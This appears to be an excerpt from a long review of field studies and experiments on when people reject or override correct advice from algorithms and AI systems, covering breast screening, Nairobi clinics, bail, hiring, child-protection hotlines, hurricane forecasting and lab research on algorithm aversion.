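In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration first approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). By 2016, over 92% of American facilities with digital mammography used such software, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, although several studies had found that it did not make diagnoses more accurate.

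*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks made by computer-aided detection software. That was mostly good judgement, since false marks outnumbered true ones, and the number of cancers found still rose by 19.5%. The share of correct marks that people reject is a more useful figure, but researchers can measure it directly only on images with known answers. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* reports one such test with chest X-rays, in which six readers dismissed 17% of the correct marks, mostly for nodules that were hard to see.

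### Accepted and rejected alerts in Germany

Two radiologists read every mammogram in Germany's screening programme. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and the group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites that introduced AI between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them.

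The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. The alert showed where the problem might be, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepting 1,077 (48%) and rejecting 1,156. The table compares the accepted alerts with the opposite disagreement, in which a radiologist was suspicious of images the AI had tagged as normal.

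| | Radiologist accepted an AI alert | Radiologist overrode a "normal" tag |
|---|---|---|
| **Examinations** | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| **Women recalled** | 541 | 1,905 |
| **Cancers found** | 204 | 20 |
| **Cancers per 100 recalls** | 38 | 1 |

Across the whole AI group, about 15 in 100 recalls found cancer. Recalls that began with an accepted alert found cancer much more often, which suggests that radiologists may have demanded too much evidence before accepting an alert. The comparison does not prove this, because the rejected alerts presumably looked weaker than the accepted ones.

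Nobody knew at the time of the study how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If cancer was a quarter as common among them as among the accepted alerts, radiologists dismissed about 55 cancers. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to see who developed the disease. The follow-up will leave some doubt, because a cancer diagnosed two years later may not have been present when the radiologist rejected the alert. Some early cancers would also never have caused harm, so a radiologist who missed one may have spared the woman unnecessary treatment. Of the 204 cancers found through accepted alerts, 61 were an early type confined to the milk ducts.

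Recalls that overrode a "normal" tag found 20 cancers, but 1,885 of these recalls found none. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the cancer detection rate would still have been about 17% higher.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some preferred to use it for examinations already tagged as normal, so these figures depend on a statistical adjustment for that preference.

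Eisemann and colleagues summarise two other trials, both from Sweden, that compared whole screening systems. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. MASAI, a randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination. Detection rose by 20%, and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. These totals show that the combined systems worked, but not how many correct alerts radiologists rejected.

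Researchers can learn more from old images because they already know which women later developed cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and it caught a quarter of the cancers that had come to light between screenings. The radiologists never saw its output, so the study did not measure how many of its correct alerts they would have accepted. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its alert threshold, so a radiologist at a new site would have had some reason to doubt alerts that had been reliable elsewhere.

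### Warnings in Nairobi's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a computer system that warns clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of the chain's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. OpenAI, whose model generated the warnings, paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

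The AI checked the patient's record as the clinician filled it in and returned one of three colours. Green meant no concerns, and yellow meant there was advice the clinician could choose to open. Red meant a serious problem and triggered a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could then change the decision, which made the AI check again, or leave it.

Penda gave the system to 57 clinicians and withheld it from 49 others at the same 15 clinics. Together, these clinicians handled nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. The AI also checked the second group's records, but without displaying its warnings. This showed how many visits would end with an unresolved red warning if clinicians saw no warnings.

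At first, 35–40% of visits ended "in red" whether or not clinicians saw the warnings. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and found most of them sound, so they looked into why clinicians were not acting on them. The system had become slow, and some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, coached the clinicians and told each one how their share of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. By the end, 20% of visits in the group that saw warnings ended in red, while the other group stayed at 40%.

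Clinicians who saw the warnings made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main part of the study. During the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better eight days later.

To judge whether the red warnings were right, 108 outside physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

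| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| **Yellow** | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| **Green** | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red warning about treatment was a good sign that something was wrong, but a red warning about tests carried no information, so ignoring it did no harm on average. These figures include visits in which the warnings were hidden, so they measure how well the colours matched the physicians' opinions, not how often clinicians were wrong to override. The physicians' opinions were also an imperfect standard, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

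Two patients died in cases where the AI had raised red warnings. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without access to the AI. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the AI recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant's clinician had access, but the case came early in the study, when red warnings did not always appear on screen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them. Neither case is evidence that a clinician read a correct warning and disbelieved it.

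### Bail judges and the defendants they detained

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

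Judges can override an algorithm because they think it is wrong about a defendant, or because they want to release more or fewer people overall. Angelova and colleagues separated these motives by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released.

Some of that 80% had been in jail, so their behaviour had to be estimated. The method relies on the fact that the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which means that the judges saw similar defendants. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

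1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score. Some judges release 80% of them, and 12% of those released get into trouble.
2. More lenient judges release 90% of the same kind of defendants, and 13% get into trouble.
3. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives about 14%. This is the estimated rate for the whole group, including those whom stricter judges detained.
4. A judge who releases the same share of defendants as the algorithm would, but sees 17% get into trouble, has chosen worse than the algorithm.

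By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, their choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

These results depend heavily on the third step, the extrapolation. Without it, the researchers had to allow for anything from all detained defendants behaving well if released to all behaving badly, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation is reasonable because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so it does not have to extend far beyond the data. Different ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

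The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better by using information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, even though that arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant.

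Following an algorithm's recommendation does not always mean believing it, either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges would face less blame for a release that went wrong if they could point to a recommendation supporting it.

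### Managers who hired against a test

Employers have the same gap in their records because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. An early version of the paper reports that the test made new workers stay in the job about 15% longer. But managers could still overrule the test, and among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more often ended up with worse hires.

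The firms had many vacancies, so the researchers could observe some of the missing outcomes. The test rated its best candidates green and weaker ones yellow. Sometimes a manager chose a yellow candidate over an available green one, and the firm later hired the green candidate for another opening. Carrier Management (2015) reports that these passed-over green candidates stayed about 8% longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them. Workers in these jobs typically stayed about three months, so the difference is roughly a week per person, which matters mainly to a firm that hires tens of thousands of people.

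The comparison covers only the greens who were hired later, and they may differ from those who went elsewhere. If the strongest candidates found other work first, passing over a green reduced length of stay by more than 8%. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire. A manager might reasonably choose a yellow who would leave sooner but work harder, and that override would wrongly appear as a mistake in these figures.

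### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an algorithm that was not working as designed, unlike those in the bail and hiring studies. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call, calculated from public records. A very high score for the risk that a child would be removed from home made an investigation "mandatory", although staff could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

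The county later found that a software fault had entered zeros in some of the records. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed the scores shown on their screens.

Staff investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory in error. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. Their ability to tell the two apart was modest, similar to that of the participants in the used-car experiment.

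Staff were much better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high, except at the very top of the scale. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared on the screen.

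The recalculated score is what the algorithm would have reported without the fault, but it doesn't measure what was happening to the child. The researchers therefore also looked at what social workers decided after visiting the families. In the same 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the staff had been right to worry about many of these children. But nobody visited the families whose calls the staff had declined, so these data would not show whether the staff had turned away a child in danger.

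Staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, where the entries were correct, so they had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought all of this probably helped, but they could not test which of these mattered. It is unclear whether staff hired after the tool arrived would have done as well.

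The staff corrected many individual decisions, apparently without realising that the software was broken. They could do this without suspecting the score, as long as they kept forming their own view of each call.

### Hurricane forecasts and Google DeepMind's model

The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in its area. Its forecasters compare many computer models and draw a single official track. In 2025 they began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the models over that season. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between each storm's predicted and actual positions.

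| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| **2** | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| **3** | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| **4** | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| **5** | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's track errors were 18% smaller than the forecasters' three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The forecasters did slightly better at five days in the Atlantic, and they predicted the strength of Pacific storms more accurately at every range. In 2026 the gap in track forecasts grew. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September DeepMind's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days, and its strength forecasts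 were about as accurate.

Forecasters can do worse than a model even when they take it seriously, so these figures don't necessarily measure how much accuracy they lost by disbelieving it. Suppose DeepMind's model predicts that a storm will hit a certain town and the other models predict landfall 60 miles to the west. A forecaster who gives DeepMind's model as much weight as all the others together will predict landfall 30 miles west of the town. If the storm hits the town, the official forecast will be 30 miles worse than DeepMind's.

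In 2025 forecasters had little reason to give DeepMind's model more weight. It was the model's first season, and it was not available for the earliest storms. Output from some of the AI models did not always arrive in time for forecasters to use it, and nobody knew until afterwards which of a dozen or so models would turn out best. These reasons were weaker in 2026, when DeepMind's model had a full season's record.

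The forecasters also try to keep the forecast consistent from one update to the next, which the error figures don't measure. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours makes it hard for officials to plan an evacuation, so the center changes its track gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest errors overall, but its early predictions jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who analysed the forecasts, thought the official track had settled on the right answer sooner.

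Hurricane Isaias, a month later, looks more like a case of too little reliance. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first sent the storm towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On 7 October the center moved its track east, but it still lay west of DeepMind's (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). The storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, two days later. The forecasters had moved only part of the way towards the model, a cautious response to disagreement between good sources, and one storm can't show whether they were too cautious.

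Forecasters would not have done well to trust AI models as a general rule either. In 2025, the European forecasting centre's AI model was good at predicting where storms would go. Forecasters who discounted its wind speeds were still right, because it underestimated storm strength so badly that simple historical averages did better.

### Where overrides helped and where they hurt

| Setting | How often people overrode | How the overrides turned out | How researchers dealt with missing outcomes |
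|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast screening** | 52% of alerts shown | Unknown for rejected alerts | Planned to follow the women |
| **Nairobi clinics** | 20% of visits ended in red after coaching | Probably harmful for treatment, harmless for tests | Outside physicians rated the visits |
| **Bail** | 18% of recommendations | Worse than the algorithm for 90% of judges | Extrapolated from lenient judges |
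| **Hiring** | Varied by manager | Worse hires | Tracked applicants hired later |
| **Child protection** | 43% of wrong "mandatory" labels, under 34% of right ones | Often corrected scores that were too low | Recalculated the scores and used the results of visits |
| **Hurricanes** | Not counted | Worse on track, as good or better on strength | None were missing |

The percentages cannot be averaged into a general override rate because each measures something different. The hotline staff and the bail judges both had information that their algorithms lacked, and both often overrode the predictions. But the hotline staff had just listened to someone describe the child's situation, whereas the judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant. Much of that report repeated facts the algorithm had already used. The remaining details helped the few judges who knew how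 to weigh them but misled most judges.

The hotline staff also had more mistakes to find. When a tool has a serious fault, many of its surprising outputs are wrong, so people who override them will often be right. The same habits would have done more harm with a tool that was working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify the wrong scores only because the county found and disclosed the fault, so their study shows what staff can do when the software is faulty.

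Settings also differ in how soon, if ever, people learn that they were wrong. A hurricane forecaster finds out within days. A radiologist learns what happened to the women she recalled, but may never hear about a cancer behind an alert she rejected. A bail judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but doesn't find out when a detained one would have behaved well, so judges may become more cautious over the years without becoming more accurate.

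None of these studies recorded whether people found the output hard to believe. Clinicians in Nairobi left warnings unresolved partly because the software was slow, some managers may have wanted a different kind of worker, and hurricane forecasters were trying to keep their predictions steady. Judges sometimes followed advice for their own reasons. Disbelief therefore accounts for an unknown share of the overrides.

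## What controlled experiments show about rejecting correct advice

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which advice is correct and change one thing at a time, such as whether people have seen the adviser make mistakes. This makes the reasons people reject advice easier to identify than they are in records of overrides.

### People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people choose between a human forecaster and a statistical model. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory read the applications of real business students and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. The model used the same information. Before the paid forecasts, one group watched 15 of the model's forecasts and learned the correct answers. A second group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third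 did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for the participants' own. But people who had seen both sets of forecasts were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its forecasts. The reported significance tests imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points.

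Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. The gap shrank to roughly 13 and 16 points, even though participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another laboratory experiment, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and the gap was about 24 points, which attachment to one's own opinion can't explain.

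People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model forecast. People's average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among those who had seen none and 2.47 among those who had made some, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better.

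Part of the reaction was justified, because people had expected far too much of the model. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six. People who had seen the model's forecasts lowered their estimate to about 15, which was still too high. But people did not always bet on the forecaster they thought was better. Among those who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would themselves, 63% of people who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of people who had.

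Participants in these experiments chose once whether to use the machine for all the paid forecasts, before seeing any of them, so nobody rejected a particular forecast. The experiments therefore show how a machine's past mistakes affect people's willingness to use it, but not how people treat a single output that looks wrong.

### A preference for advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave people the same number as advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the number was an average of earlier participants' estimates.

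They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

In one experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Someone who first guessed 183 and ended at 174 had moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, and so gave the advice a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 meant ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 meant adopting it completely.

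| Task | Participants | Average weight, "algorithm" | Average weight, "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guess a person's weight** | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **Forecast songs' chart positions** | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| **Predict romantic attraction** | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The averages were 0.42 standard deviations apart in the first experiment and 0.44 in the third, which psychologists usually call small to medium effects. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romantic attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

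People preferred the algorithm but still relied on it too little. The advice was very close to the true weight of the man in the photograph, 164 pounds, but participants who thought it came from an algorithm moved their estimates less than halfway towards it.

### What reconciles the two results

The two papers agree that people who have not seen the algorithm make mistakes tend to prefer it to a human. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Later writers often cited those experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although Dietvorst and colleagues had tested the effect of seeing errors.

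Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no forecasts. Participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. People give most advice less weight than their own opinion, so discounting a machine's advice does not necessarily mean they distrust machines.

The task also matters. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, combined the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, they found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people in consumer research and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion varied with the kind of task and the label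 researchers gave the AI. Zehnle and colleagues suggest that resistance often results from how researchers study it.

Operators who get a surprising output are usually in the situation that produces algorithm aversion. They already have an opinion that the output contradicts, and they have probably seen the machine fail before. A general liking for algorithms may therefore do little to stop them from suppressing a correct result.

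People may be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), letting people adjust the forecasts even slightly was enough to have this effect. But when a correct answer is surprising, people can also adjust it back towards what they expected, as the UNIVAC team did.

Another possible remedy is to tell people where the algorithm is weak. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. Some had no help, and the rest saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while three others were also shown either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or how often it had been right about similar people. All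 participants learned the correct answer after each decision, so those with the AI saw it fail about once in every five cases.

Any information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions. The last two groups were also better at telling when to follow the AI, and those who saw its record on similar people did slightly better. Half of the AI's wrong predictions came with misleadingly high confidence or accuracy figures. Even so, participants could treat a mistake as evidence about one kind of case rather than a reason to stop using the AI altogether.

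### How false alarms affect later responses

People learn that an alarm makes errors when its warnings repeatedly turn out to be unnecessary. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students alarms of varying reliability while they worked on another task. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, which is called probability matching.

Ignoring alarms at the rate they are false works badly if nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, even though it seems fair. If 75 of 100 alarms are real and a person ignores 25 at random, they will miss about 19 real events to avoid about six needless responses. Responding to every alarm would be better unless a needless response did more than three times as much harm as a miss.

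Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested whether the kind of unnecessary alarm matters. They put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Sixteen had no collision warning system, and the other 48 had one of three systems, all of which sounded an alarm for the same five real hazards. One system gave no other alarms. Another also gave 12 of what this report calls nuisance alarms, which sounded when a nearby vehicle did something that could have become dangerous but didn't, such as edging into the driver's lane and moving back. The third gave 12 extra alarms unconnected with anything on the road.

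| Extra alarms | Share of all alarms that were for real hazards | Drivers braked at the extra alarms | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | | 3.3 |
| **With a visible cause** | 29% | 82% of the time | 3.8 |
| **Random** | 29% | 35% of the time | 2.5 |

The systems with extra alarms were equally accurate, but drivers trusted them very differently. The braking figures exaggerate the contrast, because a vehicle edging into the lane is a reason to brake even without an alarm. The drivers' responses to four of the real hazards are better evidence. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than those with either of the other systems. Drivers who had heard alarms with a visible cause braked more often than any other group.

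Lees and Lee's explanation is that drivers learn how the system works from an alarm with a visible cause, even if they did not need it, but learn only that the system is unreliable from a random alarm. Distracted drivers still reacted faster with the random alarms than with no warnings. The type of system made no significant difference for the fifth hazard, a parked car that pulled out suddenly. Collisions were rare in every group.

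The drivers heard an extra alarm about every two minutes for less than half an hour, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stayed so tolerant for a year. The alarms' visible causes also resembled real danger. Staff at Enbridge also thought they understood their leak alarms, but they had a harmless cause in mind, which gave them a reason to dismiss the next alarm. An understandable alarm probably builds trust only if the operator would want to know about its cause.

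### Doctors and other experts

Experience makes people more confident in their own opinions. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than the public did, which made their estimates less accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 180 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability of each disease, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved diagnoses, but seeing the AI's estimates did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

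When the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own, they gave the AI's information too little weight relative to theirs. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates came from the same image. If a faint shadow has already persuaded a radiologist that the patient has pneumonia, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds less than a second test would. Giving the AI too little weight makes people move too little towards its estimate, but counting the same evidence twice can make them move too far. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first error but could make the second worse.

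In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

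Some of the doctors may never have received the correct diagnosis from GPT-4, so that result may not show doctors rejecting correct advice. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the doctors asked it whatever they liked.

A successor trial in 2025, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care, and had a better outcome. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The coaching period in the Nairobi clinics also suggests that doctors can get better at using AI advice. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these trials are weak evidence of how far current systems outperform doctors, but they do show that experts given a capable AI don't necessarily benefit from it.

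*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the human alone. Rejecting correct advice could cause such losses, but so could accepting wrong advice, and the average does not separate the two.

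### When two AI systems agree or disagree

The trivia experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did separate the two errors. It put 23 experienced quiz players into teams, each with two AI teammates in every game. The human players first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before deciding on a final answer.

The teams failed to adopt correct help in only 3.9% of their opportunities. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because players with no expectation have no reason to find an answer implausible. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or were not confident in the one they had, and they adopted an AI's answer in 96% of those cases.

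When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When the AIs disagreed and one was correct, teams switched to the correct answer 45% of the time. Players were far more likely to keep a wrong answer when one AI supported it and the other gave the correct one, failing to switch 64.5% of the time.

The study describes the 64.5% figure as confirmation bias, which may be too harsh. A team whose answer matches one AI's has two votes against one, and siding with the majority is often sensible. However, the votes may not have been independent, since a question that misleads people can mislead an AI in the same way. Determining whether the players were miscalibrated would require comparing these cases with those in which the team and one AI agreed on the right answer.

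The players learned to pick the correct AI more often when the two disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. However, the researchers did not randomize when the AIs agreed, and the questions on which they disagreed were probably harder. Comparing questions with and without agreement therefore cannot show how much of the difference the agreement itself caused.

Players tended to trust the AI's written explanations when they quoted the question or resembled its wording, although signs of sound reasoning better predicted whether the answer was right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that chatbots express correct and incorrect claims in the same fluent, confident language. This can make a wrong answer look ordinary, which a bare number from the UNIVAC could not do. Experiments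 with bare numbers may therefore overstate how readily people reject a chatbot's advice.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

If people get worn out by needless alarms, they might listen more closely to an adviser that sometimes stays silent. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this with personal finance decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks.

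Each person made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Every decision had two equally good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For half the participants, the AI gave advice every time. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, picked at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. All its advice was correct, but participants received no feedback.

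The effect depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. The researchers classed the top 30% on a self-rating scale as experts.

| Share who accepted the advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated experts** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Many of these rejections did no harm, since a person who had already chosen one good option lost nothing by refusing the other. But when self-rated experts first chose a poor option, those who received advice every time accepted it in 57% of cases early on and only 41% later, so by the end they were rejecting most of the advice that would have corrected them. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance in such cases rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 182 decisions, so they are less certain than the main result.

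The effect disappeared when Wolczynski and colleagues replaced self-rated knowledge with the accuracy of people's first answers, so actual skill did not explain it. They think constant advice tires confident people, who have to weigh each recommendation against their own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale), but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about two of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance.

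The researchers chose at random when the AI would give no advice, so its abstentions carried no information. An AI that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would also improve the average quality of its advice. But abstaining could do harm if the AI withheld the results that looked strange, a rule that would have hidden the ozone hole if NASA's software had used it.

### Whether people reject advice because it looks implausible

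Almost none of these experiments varied how believable the advice was. The 2015 participants chose a forecaster before seeing the forecasts that counted, and the finance advice always recommended a reasonable option. Lees and Lee's simulator experiment comes closest, because some alarms had a visible cause and others did not, but all of those alarms were unnecessary. It shows that inexplicable alarms weaken drivers' response to later ones, but it doesn't show how drivers respond to an inexplicable alarm that is correct.

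Yaniv (2004) found that people gave advice less weight the farther it was from their first estimate. Logg and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their weight-guessing experiment and found none. However, they report checking whether reliance rose or fell with the first estimate itself, rather than with its distance from the advice. If people who guessed 120 pounds and people who guessed 210 had both dismissed the advice of 163, this check could have missed the effect.

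A forecast's distance from someone's guess is also an imperfect measure of implausibility, because a distant forecast can still seem possible, especially if the guess was uncertain. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a more relevant 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues, in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Collins, Hahn and colleagues varied how surprising a claim was, but they measured how reliable the speaker seemed, not whether people rejected correct advice.

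A proper test would need both correct and incorrect advice at each level of implausibility. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of its ordinary-looking answers and 30% of its strange-looking ones. It is sensible to doubt the strange ones more, but if an experimenter makes every answer correct, the same habit will look like a bias. The test would also have to let people learn how often strange answers are right, then measure whether they reject more of them than that record justifies.

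None of the experiments described here tested whether having a harmless explanation available causes people to dismiss correct warnings, as the inquiries into Three Mile Island and Mount Salak suggest. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same correct warning and telling only half of them that a sensor sometimes sticks or that a map contains errors.

The rarity of real events is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Lees and Lee's drivers met five real hazards in less than half an hour, while an Enbridge operator could work for years without seeing a rupture. Participants in Behzad and colleagues' experiment made 40 decisions each. If a real event occurred once in 1,000 decisions, it would take about 25 such participants to produce one event and 2,500 to produce 100, and nearly all of them would see none.

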